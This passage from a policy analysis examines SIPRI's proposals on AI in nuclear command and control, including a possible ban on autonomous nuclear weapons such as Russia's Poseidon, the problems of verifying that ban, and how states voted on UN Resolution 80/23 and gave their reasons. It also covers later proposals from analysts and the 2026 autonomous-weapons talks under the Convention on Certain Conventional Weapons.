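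The last group of proposals would use AI to reduce nuclear risk. The United States already uses it to model the safety and reliability of its warheads and to detect illicit nuclear activity. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration have developed software that identifies potentially harmful conversations about nuclear technology. SIPRI presents this group as an opportunity for joint action by nuclear-armed states, but its examples are mainly national programmes, and most concern safety or proliferation rather than escalation. Its proposal to train officials and diplomats to recognise AI-generated content is more directly relevant to a crisis, since fake videos spread during the India-Pakistan conflict in May 2025.

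### Which steps could come first

SIPRI gives only a partial timetable. The table combines the hints about timing in SIPRI's two governance papers and fills the gaps with estimates based on how much agreement and access each measure would need.

| Period | Measure | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Near term | Discussions at REAIM and CEND, and written submissions from states | Stated by SIPRI |
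| Near term | Fail-safe reviews and national testing standards | Reconstruction: each state can act alone |
| Short to medium term | AI hotlines | Stated by SIPRI, but Su and colleagues list hotlines as a longer-term step |
| Short to medium term | National declarations on AI in nuclear forces | Reconstruction: SIPRI places them after confidence-building measures but gives no period |
| Later | Agreed rules for military conduct involving AI | Reconstruction: rivals would have to negotiate them |
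| Later | Exchange of test results and joint data centres | Stated by Su and colleagues |
| Later | A UN group of governmental experts or open-ended working group | SIPRI says "eventually" |

The early steps have the best chance of adoption because they require governments to talk or publish, not to open their systems to inspection. For the same reason, they would do little to restrain a government that had already decided to give AI a larger nuclear role. The table omits the proposed ban because where it belongs in the table depends on what it would prohibit.

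### A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons

SIPRI recommends choosing a "concrete and easily achievable goal for the near term" and gives an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an example. The example is hard to reconcile with SIPRI's expectation that states will resist blanket prohibitions on capabilities. The best argument for the ban is that governments find it easier to give up a weapon none of them has deployed, and SIPRI notes that no autonomous nuclear system is thought to be in operation.

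However, SIPRI says the ban might have to cover all dual-capable platforms, since a state could otherwise avoid it by calling a nuclear system conventional. This would demand much more of nuclear-armed states, which would have to accept limits on some of the conventional weapons they most want to modernise. A dual-capable fighter aircraft or cruise missile would come under the ban even if its owner wanted autonomy only for conventional missions. Such a broad ban is unlikely to be achievable soon. A narrower ban would be easier to agree on, but it would leave a large loophole.

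Poseidon shows how soon the question could become practical. Russia designed the nuclear-powered drone to cross an ocean and strike coastal targets. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, describes it as a second-strike weapon, 24 metres long, with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres. In October 2025 Putin said that Russia had launched one from a submarine and run its nuclear power plant for the first time. The Khabarovsk, the first of three submarines in a class designed to carry Poseidon, began sea trials on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs. Russia has started building the second.

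Poseidon may still be years from entering service. Putin said in July 2026 that the project was in its final stage and that Russia was moving towards putting the weapon on combat duty, as Petrov (2026) reported in *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство*. He had been similarly optimistic in February 2024. Russian experts quoted in *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, expect the navy to receive the Khabarovsk within one or two years and the first Poseidons to begin combat duty before 2030. A ban agreed now would come before deployment, but after Russia had invested heavily in the weapon and its submarines.

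Whether the ban would apply to Poseidon depends on the meaning of "autonomous". There are at least three possible definitions:

- If the ban covers only machines that decide to start a nuclear attack, Poseidon may be legal. One of the Russian experts says that it can wait in the ocean and begin its mission on receiving a signal, which suggests that a human would give the order.
- If it covers any uncrewed nuclear weapon that navigates by itself, Poseidon would be illegal. Negotiators would then have to explain why ballistic and cruise missiles, which also reach their targets without a human steering them, should remain legal.
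- If it covers weapons that select their own targets, the answer may depend on the mission. A city on the coast stays in one place, so a crew could enter its position before launch. The same Russian expert says that Poseidon can also attack groups of ships. Ships move and radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so the drone might have to find them itself.

Russia could probably accept the first definition without changing Poseidon, but the second would require it to give up the weapon. SIPRI raises concerns about Poseidon elsewhere in its report but does not say whether its proposed ban would cover Poseidon.

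### Checking compliance

Inspectors could check some of these bans much more easily than others. A ban on Poseidon as a type of weapon would give them a physical object to look for. Satellites can observe submarines under construction and the port facilities that serve them, and other states could count Poseidon's carriers and ask to inspect their launch tubes. Russia would have to agree to inspections on board, which seems unlikely after New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

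A ban on autonomy would require inspectors to examine software. Su and colleagues note that AI does not necessarily change a weapon's physical signature, and that it is even harder to establish how far AI influenced a decision or what role humans played. They call the access needed to verify this in nuclear systems "practically impossible", even between states that cooperate. An inspector might see a version of Poseidon's software that waits for a human order, and the crew could install a different version after the inspector left.

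Earlier nuclear treaties relied on measurements that both sides could repeat. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the outwardly identical SS-25, which was allowed. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Researchers are developing methods to interpret how neural networks work internally, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think these yet provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept. They compare the problem with that of biological weapons, which states banned in 1972 without ever agreeing on a formal system to verify the ban.

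Fujimoto and Benz propose research into monitoring the computing power that countries use to develop military AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely linked to risk in military systems than in general-purpose ones. Even if they are right, such monitoring could miss a weapon like Poseidon, because software that follows a planned route and waits for a signal may need little computing power. In their March paper, Su and colleagues instead favour confidence-building measures that could develop into formal agreements. Under this approach, an early ban on autonomous nuclear weapons would rely largely on each state's word about its software.

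## How states and analysts responded

Soon after SIPRI published its October 2025 report, the UN General Assembly easily passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it, even though most of them had said that humans should make nuclear decisions. Mexico, which led the drafting, had begun consulting other governments in July, so the resolution was not a reaction to the report, but the vote shows how governments regard several of SIPRI's ideas.

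SIPRI took part in discussions around the vote. In late October, while the General Assembly's First Committee was meeting to debate disarmament, SIPRI held an event on military AI with the German mission to the UN. In *Tech Won't Save Us*, Acheson (2025) describes speaking there. The event may have brought SIPRI's work to delegates' attention, but it does not show that the work changed anyone's vote.

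### What the General Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta had joined Mexico in sponsoring the draft. The resolution demanded that humans keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, whether or not those systems use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI in these systems would not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. The resolution is not legally binding, and states can withhold details for national security reasons.

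The table compares the resolution's four operative paragraphs with the nearest SIPRI proposals.

| What the Assembly did | Nearest SIPRI proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems | A declaration on human control by all nuclear-armed states | SIPRI wants the states to make the commitment themselves |
| Urged nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies and report on them voluntarily | Published national strategies for AI in nuclear forces | Under the NPT, "nuclear-weapon states" means only five of the nine nuclear-armed states |
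| Called for common understandings and confidence-building measures | Joint risk assessments and crisis hotlines | The Assembly named no specific measure |
| Put the subject on the agenda of its 81st session, in 2026 | A UN study and, eventually, an expert group | The Assembly set up neither |

The demand in the first row goes further than both the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the 2022 formula, which also covers the critical actions behind that decision. It applies to the NC3 systems themselves, which could include a satellite that detects launches or a network that relays messages. The resolution does not specify what a person would have to do to control such a system.

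On autonomy, the Assembly asked only for a policy that AI will not start a nuclear decision by itself, which resembles the narrowest version of the ban SIPRI suggested. The operative paragraphs also leave out conventional forces, although much of SIPRI's work concerns the danger that AI in those forces could threaten another state's nuclear weapons.

Mexico and its partners addressed the fear that a rule on human control might legitimise nuclear use ordered by humans. All three paragraphs on human control apply "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Zimbabwe told the First Committee that its vote in favour was not "a license for any use or threat of use", according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Iran also voted for the text but insisted that reducing risk cannot replace disarmament. The wording therefore seems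 to have satisfied at least some of the states most likely to raise this objection.

### The vote

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan, the remaining nuclear-armed states, abstained.

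States also voted separately on two paragraphs, as recorded in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). They voted 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions, to keep a passage in the preamble about AI's technical weaknesses, including malfunction, intrusion and biased data. They voted 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions, to keep the decision to return to the subject at the 81st session. They did not vote separately on the demand for human control. This suggests that at least some of the dispute was over how the resolution described the technology and whether the Assembly should keep discussing it.

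### The reasons nuclear-armed states gave

France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly explained their votes on 31 October, after the First Committee had approved the draft. According to France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), they could not support a text that did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They also repeated their 2022 commitment to human control, so the Trump administration renewed a promise made under the Biden administration. SIPRI wants all five NPT nuclear weapon states to confirm this principle together, and three of them had now jointly reaffirmed it.

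The three governments did not say which benefits they meant. The resolution mentions some, but they concern disarmament, such as using AI to help verify that a state has given up its weapons. It does not list improved early warning as a benefit.

Some states without nuclear weapons were also concerned about the balance of the text. Japan, an American ally, abstained because it wanted more attention to AI's opportunities. Switzerland thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also abstained on the passage about technical weaknesses, arguing that the passage mixed general digital risks with those specific to AI. Switzerland still voted for the resolution as a whole, so the text's limited attention to AI's benefits probably does not fully explain why France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it.

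A broader dislike of international rules on AI may also explain the United States' objection. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a more general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but opposed this one. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation warned of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralised control. France and the United Kingdom neither opposed the general resolution nor abstained on it, so their objection seems more specific to nuclear weapons.

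*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, reports that Russia argued the General Assembly should not take up the subject before the nuclear weapon states had discussed it among themselves. The argument has some merit, since these states know their own systems best and SIPRI also wants them to talk directly. But Russia had reportedly shown little interest in an earlier American attempt at such talks. Russia could delay both discussions by avoiding talks among the nuclear weapon states while insisting that those talks come first.

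China's reasons for abstaining are less clear. Mennesson and Harjani write only that they were similar to those of the other nuclear weapon states. The resolution took note of China's Lima pledge and urged other countries to make similar ones, which may have made it easier for China to abstain than to vote against it.

According to Mennesson and Harjani, Pakistan mainly objected that the resolution covered too little. It wanted the Assembly to consider nuclear risks from AI outside NC3, and it thought the resolution ignored differences in how states manage their command systems and how much they disclose about them. Pakistan's concern about risks outside NC3 closely matches SIPRI's view of the AI–nuclear nexus. It also fits Pakistan's experience of the Indian missile strikes in May 2025. In another UN statement, Pakistan asked how an AI-driven command system would react if it detected a high-speed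 missile. Pakistan argued that governance of military AI should be firmly based in the UN, so it did not abstain because it objects to UN involvement in general.

Although India abstained in the vote, its delegate told the First Committee on 3 November that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". The October SIPRI report had found no clear official Indian position on AI and nuclear weapons. With India's statement, at least six of the nine nuclear-armed states had publicly accepted some form of human control. India abstained because it thought that states did not yet share an understanding of key concepts, that AI might improve NC3, and that "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized".

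Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from Israel or North Korea.

A government could affirm human control and still decline to vote for the resolution, because supporting it would also have meant accepting the Assembly's description of the risks, its request to publish policies, and its plan to return to the subject. The demand's wide scope may also have discouraged some states, because they could not be sure which existing software it covered. India's comment about unclear concepts suggests this, but France, the United Kingdom and the United States did not raise the issue in their explanation.

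These objections suggest that SIPRI's proposals for national declarations have better prospects than those that depend on the UN. The three Western nuclear powers and India were willing to state their own policies in public, but not to let other countries write the terms. National declarations still have limits, because each government can choose wording that fits what it already does.

### Whether the resolution created a useful forum

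Analysts who wrote about the resolution disagreed mainly over how much it could achieve. RSIS researchers Mennesson and Harjani regard it as a "key platform" for continuing talks between countries. They think it has already created some expectations about responsible behaviour. Four of the five NPT nuclear weapon states opposed it, and they take this as a sign that those governments wanted to guard against such expectations. In their view, the main task now is to work out what human control and oversight require in practice, and how to hold states accountable when their systems are secret.

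The platform is modest, however. When Mexico introduced the draft, it assured delegates that the text proposed no new mechanism or process and would have no budgetary implications, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). These assurances may have won some votes, but they also meant that the resolution provided no expert group to study the problem and no staff to collect national policies. It guaranteed an agenda item, which lets states resume the discussion but does not oblige nuclear-armed states to contribute.

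Egypt regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the draft's original ambition during the consultations, and that the nuclear weapon states still did not support it. This shows a risk in SIPRI's strategy of starting with limited steps, because a weaker text may attract more countries but not those with nuclear weapons.

Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat emphasise these limits in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. They call the resolution constructive but believe that rivalry gives nuclear-armed states more reason than ever to use AI in NC3. They reproduce Alice Saltini's comparison of American, Chinese and Russian sources, all of which present AI as a way to improve early warning and support command decisions. A government that expects such an advantage, or fears that its rival will get it first, has little reason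 to accept outside restrictions.

Patil and Rawat see few signs that India will automate its NC3 in the short to medium term, because political leaders keep tight control over nuclear weapons and the country's defence AI industry is still young. But they want India to upgrade its NC3 so it can retaliate after an attack, and they warn against rigid doctrine while other nuclear-armed states are changing theirs. Their advice illustrates the problem SIPRI hopes to manage, which is that a country can support human control in principle and still feel pressure to adopt more AI because of what it thinks its neighbours are doing.

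None of these analysts discusses the SIPRI papers. Their commentaries are independent judgements on similar questions and are not evidence that SIPRI influenced the debate.

### Proposals for the next steps

More than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders, attended an assembly on AI and nuclear war in Rome in July 2026. In the Rome Declaration, participants called for a treaty to prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. Such a treaty would go further than the small, practical steps SIPRI prefers, but "reckless" is vague enough that any nuclear-armed state could claim its own use of AI was careful.

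In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin takes the treaty proposal seriously but recommends that states begin with existing tools. Several of his suggestions overlap with SIPRI's. He wants governments to test their hotlines regularly, add procedures for incidents involving AI, give notice of exercises with autonomous or dual-capable systems, and repeat fail-safe reviews as the technology changes. He sees these measures as a way to give leaders more time in a crisis. He also favours de-alerting, which means keeping weapons in a condition that makes them slower to launch.

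Gryazin is more precise than most governments about what human control should include. He argues that leaders must at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to ignore it. The Lima statement settled none of these points. These requirements would be useful to negotiators because they apply to the advice leaders receive as well as to the launch order. The time requirement would be the hardest to meet, especially for neighbours such as India and Pakistan.

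He also proposes that the five NPT nuclear weapon states agree on an agenda covering human control, communication after incidents, and the treatment of AI-generated assessments in warning systems. Talks on that agenda would advance SIPRI's proposal for a joint confirmation by the five and would meet Russia's stated objection to starting in the General Assembly. They would still exclude India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

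Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, focused on how quickly armed forces are adopting AI. In remarks to the same assembly, published by the association as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he quoted the commander of US nuclear forces, who heads US Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM). The commander had said in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and that the technology helped to analyse large streams of data. He did not say that it was part of missile warning or the transmission of launch orders, so the statement is stronger evidence of AI in the command's general work than in its most sensitive systems.

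Kimball worries that speed could weaken human oversight of both a nuclear decision and the plans behind it. A president might personally order a strike but choose from options that software had largely prepared months earlier. The Lima pledge would not clearly cover that preparation, though the 2022 formula might, depending on whether the United States considers the preparation "critical".

### The talks on autonomous weapons

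In separate talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, countries had spent years discussing lethal autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to begin negotiating an agreement by the end of 2026, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so. Instead, at a week-long conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, countries agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

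Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia, while activists at the conference blamed both Russia and the United States. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution over the objections of every nuclear-armed state, but it cannot make them comply.

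The outcome supports SIPRI's advice that nuclear-armed states should discuss AI in nuclear command separately from the Geneva talks. If they waited for those talks to define human control, they could wait until 2028 or longer. The outcome is also a setback for SIPRI's proposals on conventional forces. Binding rules on autonomous weapons might have restricted some of the drones that can attack early-warning radars or bomber bases. SIPRI's idea of keeping such weapons away from nuclear infrastructure will now have to be pursued some other way.
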